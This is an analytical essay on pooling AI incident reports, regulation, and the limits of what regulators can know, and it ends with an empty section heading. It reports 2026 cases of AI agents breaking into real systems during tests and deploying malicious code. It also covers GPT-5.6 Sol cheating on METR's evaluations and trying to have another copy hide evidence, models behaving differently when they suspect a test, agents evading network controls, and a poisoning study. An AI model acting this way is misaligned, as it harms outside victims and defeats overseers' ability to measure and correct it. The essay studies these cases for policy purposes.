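Some judgements about risk depend on comparing reports from different developers. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for the risk of losing control of AI systems. Level 2 means isolated incidents among systems in use, and level 3 means several incidents that show a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses. A developer can look for such a pattern among its own customers, but it needs other developers' reports to tell whether the pattern extends across the industry.

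### A calculation with five firms

Take five firms that each expect one incident a year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate λ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* incidents in a year:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

This year each of the five firms reports three incidents. If a firm averages one a year (λ = 1), the chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + ½), or about 8%, so each firm could attribute its total to bad luck. Even if the underlying rate hasn't changed, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the five will have such a year.

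A regulator who adds up the firms' counts finds 15 incidents where 5 were expected, and chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. The table shows this result and how it changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Count | Expected in a normal year | Chance of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm looks only at its own incidents | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| Five firms report everything | 15 | 5 | 0.02% |
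| Firms report 40%, but the regulator thinks they report everything | 6 | 5 | 38% |
| Firms report 40%, and the regulator knows it | 6 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Firms report everything, but 6 of the 15 reports are duplicates | 9 | 5 | 7% |
| One shared tool causes every incident | 3 failures of the tool | 1 failure | 8% |

Firms have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, so a regulator should expect to receive reports of only some of them. Suppose a normal year has five incidents, and the regulator receives six reports. If it assumes that firms reported every incident, the year looks normal. If it knows that firms report only 40% of incidents, it should expect two reports in a normal year, and six looks suspicious. The evidence is still weaker than with full reporting, because the regulator can't recover the information in the nine or so missing reports.

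The regulator also has to know the current reporting rate. If the firms have become more open and now report 80% of incidents, a normal year produces four reports, and the chance of six or more is 21%. This is a practical problem in 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The number of known incidents rose partly because people had started looking, so the rise alone does not show that agents became more dangerous.

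All of these figures depend on incidents being independent. Duplicate reports violate this condition, and they are likely when a developer, its contractor and the victim can each report the same event. Removing the duplicates gives the regulator a weaker but correct signal.

Combined counts are harder to interpret when incidents share a cause. Suppose all five firms use the same tool, and each time it fails, all five have an incident. If the tool fails three times when one failure was expected, the firms report 15 incidents, but that total is no more surprising than one firm's count of three. The regulator gains nothing by adding up the reports, but by reading them it would learn that all 15 involve the same tool. AI developers share contractors, benchmarks and probably many training methods, so a regulator may learn more from reading reports side by side than from counting them.

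### Four developers and one contractor

One such case in 2026 involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that tests models for several developers. In its "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One fictional company also had the same name as a real web domain. Some models that could not reach the fictional target found the real domain and attacked it.

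| Developer | What its models broke into | When | When the developer learned of it | When the public did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 24 July, through its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A website with the fictional target's name | Not stated | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | A third-party service | Not stated | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
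| Google | Three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Meta's part of the table comes from Hamit (2026), *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, and Google's comes mainly from Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Sabin also reports, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

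All four developers shared the contractor and the unintended internet connection. Whether they shared a single cause depends on what counts as a cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces its customers' disclosures to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic describes three scenarios. In the first, the fictional company's name matched a real domain. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. The open connection explains all three scenarios, but the matching name explains only the first.

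The same events at Anthropic therefore count as part of one issue, as three incidents or as six test runs. The developers' own disclosures add up to eight break-ins, but some may be duplicates. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same domain, so the website in OpenAI's disclosure may belong to one of Anthropic's three organisations. Irregular could clear this up, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not say how many incidents there had been.

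Two other breaches that summer look similar but had different causes. The attack on Hugging Face began in tests that OpenAI ran without Irregular. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access in a cyber test that began on 25 July so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It did not clearly tell them what they could use the connection for. AISI later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test. According to OpenAI, two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another developer's model. That model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, posed online as invented people, inserted malicious code into a real software project and tried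 to trick developers with phishing emails, as Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In one of the AISI events, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. AISI could work out how that happened because it was running both models, but neither developer could have done so from its own records alone.

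### Whether earlier pooling would have revealed the fault

A regulator that had collected reports in May or June would not have learned about the open connection, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of it before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Pooling the raw records might not have helped either. Irregular ran these tests for all four developers, so it already had much of what a central database would have contained. It says the break-ins were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of attacks the models were supposed to carry out, and ordinary monitoring software also flags most of those as suspicious.

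A warning would probably have been more useful than a larger database. Anthropic started searching two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and found all three incidents within about a day. If a warning had prompted Anthropic to search at the beginning of May, it might have found the April break-in, and Irregular might have closed the connection before some of the later incidents. But it is unclear who could have sent that warning. Even if other developers had heard about the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents used from May, they might not have thought to check their contractors' tests for internet access.

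The information travelled quickly within the industry once one company knew. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, faster than any of the state reporting laws would have required. People outside the industry had to wait much longer. On 7 August Irregular would not tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. Irregular said in its August statement that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google had not done so.

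Google had informed federal authorities and the three companies Gemini broke into, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google did not think it had to tell the public, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. It compared the break-ins to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the company. Anthropic published comparable incidents six days after finding them. A regulator with reports from both developers would have seen this difference in disclosure in early August, and could have told the public that the fault had affected four developers.

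A central regulator could also have compared how the models behaved. Because of the same contractor's mistake, several of them attacked real systems and had a chance to notice. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model from Anthropic stopped, and Google says that Gemini did too. OpenAI said only that its model mistook the website for part of the exercise, and Meta did not address the question in its first statement. Anthropic thinks its newer models may be responding better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. An analyst with the transcripts from all four developers could make a better comparison.

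### Why reports are hard to combine

The first obstacle is that people count different things. Arguments over the wording of the state and European laws have already shown how much depends on definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers harm that an AI system causes but not attacks on the system by outsiders, so a count based on it would leave out model theft. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company says four developers made roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions between July and October. When he adds other documented cases, his count rises to more than 80.

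NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance from October, offers a common definition, but it covers only "uninstructed" actions. The break-ins probably qualify, because the agencies' examples include agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error. A developer could still argue that its models were following instructions in Irregular's tests, since they had orders to attack a company of that name. The agencies have left a common way of scoring severity for later.

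The guidance could also produce duplicate reports. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its data is the target. A break-in by an AI system can be both, so the victim might report it to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, while the developer might report it to the centres at NIST and the NSA named in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Unless the reports share a reference number, an analyst might not realise that they describe the same event.

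Many reports also lack a denominator, the number of runs or hours in which an incident could have happened. Three incidents in 1,000 runs are much more worrying than three in a million. California and New York do not ask for this number. Anthropic and Irregular each published something like it, but their rates aren't comparable because Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, while Irregular counted its own advanced simulations. Some companies may be unable to find the right number. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty setup months later could tell a customer which of its runs had used it.

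Even good reports may be scattered across different authorities. From January 2027, a developer might have to report one event to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and Australia plans to add another recipient. Each authority has its own deadline and confidentiality rules, and some states limit what their agencies can share about internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena point out that most of the cost of a report arises before anyone receives it, so a government gets little value from that spending if the report stays in one office.

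Few officials have the time and expertise to do the analysis. The NIST centre CAISSI, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Delo puts the figure at $15 million, which would still be far below Britain's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Officials have also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Kolt and colleagues say that a recipient of safety reports should have independence, technical competence, secure systems and the power to respond. CAISSI now looks weak on at least two of these.

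### California's annual summaries

California will be the first state to produce a pooled account of incidents, in an anonymised annual summary. The Office of Emergency Services sends the summary to the governor and the legislature, and has to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The state's first report, due in January 2027, may contain very little. Officials did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable, and the break-ins during Irregular's tests do not seem to have injured anyone. The state could therefore report zero incidents for a year in which four leading developers disclosed break-ins by their models. Readers who don't know how narrowly the state defines a reportable incident might find that reassuring.

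Anonymity also conflicts with the main purpose of pooling reports. If several companies had reported the fault in Irregular's tests, the most useful fact for other developers would have been the contractor's name. But only a few companies use such a contractor, so naming it would help readers guess which developers had reported. The office could solve this by publishing a summary without the name and warning the other developers privately, but SB 53 doesn't require it to warn them.

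An annual report is also too slow for warnings, because a fault reported in January could become public almost a year later. The summaries may be more useful for tracking long-term trends if the state also publishes how many companies could have reported and, ideally, how many test runs they carried out.

### Common formats and agreements between authorities

The easiest improvement would be a common reporting form. It could give each event a reference number that the developer, contractor and victim all use. It could also ask for the model, the contractor, the software involved, how the company found the incident and how many runs it searched. California, New York and Illinois already define critical safety incidents identically, so they could adopt the same form without first agreeing on a definition. GovAI recommends rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways of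 attributing actions to particular agents. SC Media's commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", like the records software companies keep of which version they deployed and with what settings. With such records, Irregular's customers could have looked up which of their runs had internet access.

A form still reflects what its designers expected. In April, nobody would have thought to ask whether a supposedly isolated test had an open internet connection. The form would therefore need space for free text and someone to read it.

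The completed forms also need to go to one place. In late 2025, the Future Society, a nonprofit, called for a national database of AI incidents, and several other research groups supported the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). However, a database of reports from frontier developers would miss some of the risk. Matias and Zhang note that researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The people who run such models may not be frontier developers with a duty to report.

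Agreements between governments are at an early stage. A French-led declaration from November commits its signatories, including Canada, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI, to early-warning systems for serious incidents and to a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. It isn't binding, and experts quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* doubt that it will work. Finland and Norway have said that experts will discuss Singapore's proposed reporting pilot, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) found no timetable.

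The incident channel between the United States and China faces the same difficulty inside each country. China has extensive powers over its companies, but Delo reports that it divides oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of China's best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

### Computing on data that stays with the firms

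Companies can also use secure multi-party computation to calculate a joint total without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose developers A, B and C had 3, 4 and 2 incidents. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Part that A holds | Part that B holds | Part that C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
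| A's 3 incidents | 41 | −60 | 22 |
| B's 4 incidents | −15 | 37 | −18 |
| C's 2 incidents | 8 | 11 | −17 |
| Total of the column | 34 | −12 | −13 |

Each company publishes only the total of its own column. The three totals add up to 9, the correct number of incidents, but B cannot infer anything about A's count from the −60 it received from A. Real systems do the arithmetic within a large fixed range of numbers, which guarantees that no one can infer anything about a count from a single part.

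Employers in Boston have used this method to measure the pay gap between men and women across the city without disclosing their payrolls. Counting AI incidents this way would take very little computing power. Companies could use a similar method to find out whether the same contractor appears in more than one company's incident records. In August, that would have identified Irregular as a shared contractor without revealing the companies' other suppliers.

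The method has three drawbacks. With so few developers, each can learn something about the others from the total. A can subtract its own 3 and learn that B and C had 6 between them. Nobody can see whether a company has entered a false number, so an auditor would still have to check the entries against the company's logs. And analysts can use the method only for questions that someone has already thought to ask. An analyst who wanted to know why one model stopped its attack and another carried on would need the transcripts. The method could replace collecting routine statistics, but it would be a poor substitute for reading reports.

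Economists proposed the same technique for banks after the financial crisis. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012), Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo showed how banks could calculate their combined exposure to a risk while keeping their individual positions secret. By then the United States had chosen the more conventional solution of having a government office collect the data.

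### The Office of Financial Research

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, other firms and their regulators struggled to work out who would lose money, partly because they had no common way of identifying Lehman's many subsidiaries in their records. Congress created the Office of Financial Research within the Treasury in 2010 to collect and standardise data for a council of financial regulators. The office can subpoena financial companies, and fees on the largest of them pay for its work.

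The office's clearest achievement is helping to lead the international effort that produced the Legal Entity Identifier, a common 20-character code for companies and funds that take part in financial transactions. More than two million organisations now have one, and analysts can use the codes to match records from different firms and countries. A reference number for AI incidents would do a similar job on a much smaller scale.

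The office has also found patterns that no single firm could have seen. In 2022 it collected data from nine dealers on a little-studied part of the repo market, where firms borrow cash for short periods against securities. Its researchers found that in most of the lending against US Treasury securities, lenders had asked for no safety margin, so borrowers could borrow the full value of their collateral. Each dealer knew its own terms, but neither the dealers nor their regulators had known how common such terms were.

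But the office took a long time to get this far. Repo lending was at the centre of the 2008 crisis, yet the office adopted its first permanent rule for collecting repo data only in 2019. In 2024, 14 years after Congress created the office, it extended collection to the part of the market covered by its 2022 study. Much of its other data belonged to other regulators, so it had to negotiate for access. It was also vulnerable to politics. The first Trump administration cut its budget and laid off some of its staff. Nobody has shown that its work prevented a crisis, though that would be very hard to prove.

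An AI authority would have an easier task in one respect, since it would deal with a handful of developers rather than thousands of financial firms. But a loan's amount, interest rate and date mean the same thing at every bank, while AI companies do not yet agree on what counts as one incident. An AI authority also could not take 14 years to fill a gap in its data, because the models and test methods would have changed many times by then. The Office of Financial Research made slow progress with roughly $100 million a year in the mid-2010s, about ten times the budget the Associated Press reports for CAISSI.

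## What reports miss: internal models and risks the developers have not found

Unlike the Office of Financial Research, which knew which banks it was studying, an AI regulator may not know that a model exists, because a developer can train one and use it internally without ever selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws passed or proposed in 2025 deal with such models and identifies three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. Second, companies assess models at particular moments, although internal models can change daily. Third, a regulator has to know about a model before it can ask about it.

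Gaps in reports on internal models matter because these models can be riskier than the versions customers get. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model edit its code, start training runs or direct other models.

### Three gaps in the law

California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers have to publish a transparency report only when they release a model. Large developers must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper think this leaves it unclear when research turns into regulated use. The ambiguity is limited in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which uses the word only to set when these reviews happen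 and requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use whether or not it is extensive.

The state laws may also exclude some internal models because they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal was trained with fewer, OpenAI would not have to mention it in anything it sends to these states.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use" and exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this as covering most internal models once a company has connected them to its tools and data, though nobody has tested that reading. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is weaker on internal models. It would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in a government evaluation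 programme, so the ban would not affect a company that doesn't plan to release its model.

The timing of assessments causes a different problem. Each release of a product gives the company an occasion to test it, but engineers may retrain an internal model every day, give it new tools or copy it for other purposes. American state laws let each company set its own criteria for which changes require new disclosures. The EU's Code of Practice asks for an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company decides whether they have. Many small changes can add up without meeting these criteria. If a company ignores any improvement below 5%, ten successive improvements of 3% would raise a model's score by about 34% without triggering a new assessment.

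Retraining can also change a model in ways its engineers don't think to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A company that retrained an internal model on its own software might test only whether the model had become better at programming.

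The last gap is that a regulator may have no power to make a developer disclose how large a model is and what it does until it has established that the law applies, and it needs those facts to establish that. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Since an internal model has no outside users, officials may hear of it only if an employee discloses it or the model breaks into another organization's server.

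New York partly deals with this by requiring large developers to register and to renew every two years. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but the law does not require it to list its models. However, the state's new office can decide what else the registration form must contain and can consider further reporting duties, so it could probably ask for a list of models without new legislation.

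The laws have changed since Kwon and Casper compared them in January 2026. The European Commission can now enforce its rules, and Illinois has passed a law that requires audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law also lets employees who work on these risks use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The table updates the comparison.

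| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal models? | Probably, once they are part of a system in use | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | As in California | As in California |
| When must the company look again? | When it judges that capabilities have changed materially | By its own criteria, with a summary about every three months | As in California | As in California |
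| How does the authority learn of a model? | Mainly from incidents, since it otherwise gets only a general description of the company's safety process | From a summary or an incident | From a summary or an incident; it also has a register of developers | From a summary or an incident |
| Who can check the company's account? | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Nobody, routinely | Nobody, routinely | An auditor, every year from 2028 |

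### What the quarterly summaries contain

The only information the states regularly receive about internal models is summaries of companies' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's law, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires a large developer to send a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" it chooses. In New York, the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same rule in Illinois.

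None of these laws specifies in much detail what a summary must contain. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York do not ask for the evaluation data, the methods or the raw incident logs, and have no way of verifying what a company writes. A developer could report that it considers its internal risk low without mentioning how many models it runs, what they can access or how it tested them. Because the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, a company also need not report a model that often misleads its engineers unless the company thinks this could lead to a disaster.

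Secrecy may make developers more candid, but it also limits who can use what they write. The provision that lets California share incident reports with the federal government, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, does not mention the internal-use summaries, so they probably have to stay with the state. An earlier text of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same omission. New York's office can share its summaries with any government body it chooses. Arnold and Llerena think assessments of internal and unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, so California may be withholding the documents that federal officials most need.

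Audits in Illinois could make the summaries more reliable. Under that earlier text, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law, including the duty to send summaries, and may see any material reasonably necessary for the audit. Someone outside the company could then compare a summary with the evidence behind it. The state would get a redacted copy of the audit report.

An audited summary can still omit something important. An agent broke into the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but by 30 June nobody at OpenAI had read the record of it. An honest summary written by OpenAI that day would not have mentioned the break-in.

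### One model, three measurements

Developers are also uncertain about some risks they have examined closely. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. If a regulator had asked whether the models could do this, the companies could accurately have answered that they didn't know. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because developers release models too quickly for anyone to evaluate them under realistic conditions.

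An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much uncertainty a single reported figure can hide. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed METR's hidden tests.

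METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and its result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

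The way METR counts cheating can change its estimate of a model's time horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails the other two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 80% of the time and its horizon is well above 16 hours. If METR discarded the five attempts that involved cheating, the success rate would be three out of five, or 60%, but the estimate would be based on half as much data.

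Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

If a regulator's form asked for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, a developer using METR's standard method would report 11.3 hours. This figure is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR had put another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. An official comparing the forms would therefore rank GPT-5.6 Sol below Mythos Preview, but it could rank far above Mythos Preview if cheating counted as success.

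How to score cheating depends on what the official wants to know. A company deciding whether to buy the model for programming should count cheating as failure, because it wants honest work. Someone worried about what a disobedient agent could do should treat cheating as evidence of ability, since finding and exploiting flaws in a test takes skill. For that purpose, the 11.3-hour figure is misleading because it comes from scoring the most worrying behaviour as a lack of ability.

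METR did not consider any of the three estimates reliable. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion seems reasonable, but a regulator would need the same scores to check it. A useful report would give all three estimates and the rate of cheating. It would also include the model's instructions, because METR believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

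### What monitoring misses

OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model and told METR about incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide the evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company able to catch these problems would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

Events that summer weakened this argument. METR published its assessment on 26 June, eight days after the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI did not notice until August. Within three weeks, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring caught some misbehaviour, but nobody could tell from those incidents how many others it had missed.

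A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also roughly estimate how many incidents monitoring misses. Suppose two teams search the same logs independently. One finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at around 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The true number may be higher, because an incident that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other too. A developer could do this with two monitoring systems and report the estimate along with its incidents.

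Without such an estimate, officials could easily misread a fall in reported incidents. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think ordinary tests before release can settle whether they have, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Models that recognise tests

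A model may behave differently when it suspects someone is testing it. METR saw substantial signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and tried to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Such behaviour is not limited to one developer's tests. Arnold and Llerena describe an earlier METR finding that a model supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version.

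If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, test results can understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs it takes to be real, but in only 1% of runs it suspects are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. The developer could report that figure in good faith, although the model would misbehave almost three times as often in real use.

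Models also mistake real targets for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in Irregular's tests. Better recognition might have helped in that case, but Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and carried on. Testers therefore need to know what a model believed as well as what it did. They can learn this from the model's written reasoning only if the developer gives them access to it and it accurately reflects what the model believed.

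Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by making it more realistic, for example by giving the model a working internet connection, but the model can then do real damage during the test.

### Whether public testing can fill the gap

A Hayekian would say these cases support the epistemic objection that a central authority cannot collect facts that do not exist yet. The objection is sound against a regulator that only collects reports. OpenAI could not have reported a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, whatever the regulator required, because nobody had one.

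A public authority can also produce new safety information by testing models itself or requiring developers to have them tested. Such testing may be worthwhile even when no company would do it. Suppose a study costs $3 million and would save each of five developers $1 million. The developers would save $5 million in total, but none would pay for the study alone. A government could fund it or charge each developer $600,000. The study would also benefit people outside these companies. Companies that have to report what they find may prefer not to look.

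The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 cyber test, in which models went beyond the test 19 times, partly supports both sides. Because the institute ran models from two developers, it could work out how GPT-5.6 Sol came to use an access token left by the other developer's agent. A developer would have had little reason to pay for a test that included a competitor's model.

A Hayekian could reply that the institute discovered this largely by accident. It was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it learned how they treated outsiders only because they went beyond the test. As in the Medicare incident, other people bore some of the burden of the discovery. The result is also hard to interpret. The count of nineteen events doesn't show how often models behave this way, and because the institute hadn't clearly told the models what they could use the internet for, it is hard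 to tell whether a model ignored its limits or didn't know them.

In an earlier, more deliberate experiment in 2025, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the material used to train a model. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting documents that made the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Bengio and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such attacks may take far fewer resources than defending against them.

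No developer could have reported this result before the researchers ran the experiment. But it only partly supports the argument for public funding, because Anthropic helped with the work and let its competitors see the result. The experiment also taught harmless gibberish to models much smaller than today's frontier models, so the finding may not apply to more serious attacks on larger models.

These examples suggest that the objection that a central regulator cannot gather dispersed safety information is stronger against reporting forms than against public authorities. A public institute can experiment as well as a company, and it can combine models that competitors would keep apart. But it has to guess which experiments will be informative, and it cannot test a model it doesn't know about. The British institute depends on developers to share their models, so a company could withhold an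 internal model it considered too valuable or too embarrassing to share.

Compulsory evaluation would reduce that dependence if the law set a trigger that companies could not easily avoid. Arnold and Llerena report that METR and others favour assessments at regular intervals, because companies may rush an assessment when a release is near. Regular assessments would suit internal models, which may never be released. Kwon and Casper discuss another trigger, the total computing power a company has used to run a model. A threshold based on this total would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but a developer would have to submit a heavily used model for testing even if it had seen no sign of danger.

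## How much a regulator has to know

How much an AI regulator must know depends largely on the kind of rule it enforces. A rule that requires testing for heavily used models can work even if officials know little about the models except how much computing power they use. The central planners Hayek criticized needed to know far more, because they had to decide what every factory should make and how. An AI regulator leaves such decisions to developers, much as a river authority can limit a paper mill's discharge without knowing how to make paper. But the river authority must know how much discharge the river can take and how much the mill releases, and nobody has equally good measurements for AI.

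### Rules or lawsuits

Governments could let victims sue instead of writing safety rules. Each developer would then choose its own precautions, and a court would examine them only after an accident. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

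A developer knows its own models better than a regulator does, which mostly favours lawsuits over regulation. The exception is a danger that several companies share. A regulator with reports from all four of Irregular's customers would have known more about the faulty tests than any single customer did.

Whether AI companies could pay is less clear. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurance might cover. He thought that many start-ups might go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to ask investors for the money. His figures are out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, while Reuters, citing a source, reported more than $65 billion for the end of July 2026. But a disaster could cost far more than $20 billion.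 Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company has no financial reason to limit damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. The essay proposes punitive damages, which make a company pay more than the cost of the harm it caused.

The chance of a lawsuit also varies. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the victim may never learn which model it was. Even a victim who knows may lose in court. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that negligence is very hard to prove while people understand the models poorly and few rules define what a careful developer would do. It adds that companies following standard industry practice are unlikely to be liable, so they have little reason to invent better safeguards.

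In a later model, Shavell showed that enforcement through lawsuits is cheaper than regulation because courts examine conduct only after harm occurs (*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). Each case is expensive, though. According to Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, victims receive only about half of the money that American courts award for such injuries, compared with an estimated 85% under the country's vaccine compensation programme. The saving also matters less for frontier AI than for road accidents, because a government can afford to monitor a handful of developers but not millions of drivers.

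Lawsuits therefore seem best suited to ordinary harm with an identifiable victim and damages the defendant can afford to pay. They work poorly for rare disasters that hurt many strangers, and preventing those disasters is the main reason for wanting a frontier AI regulator.

### What better information is worth

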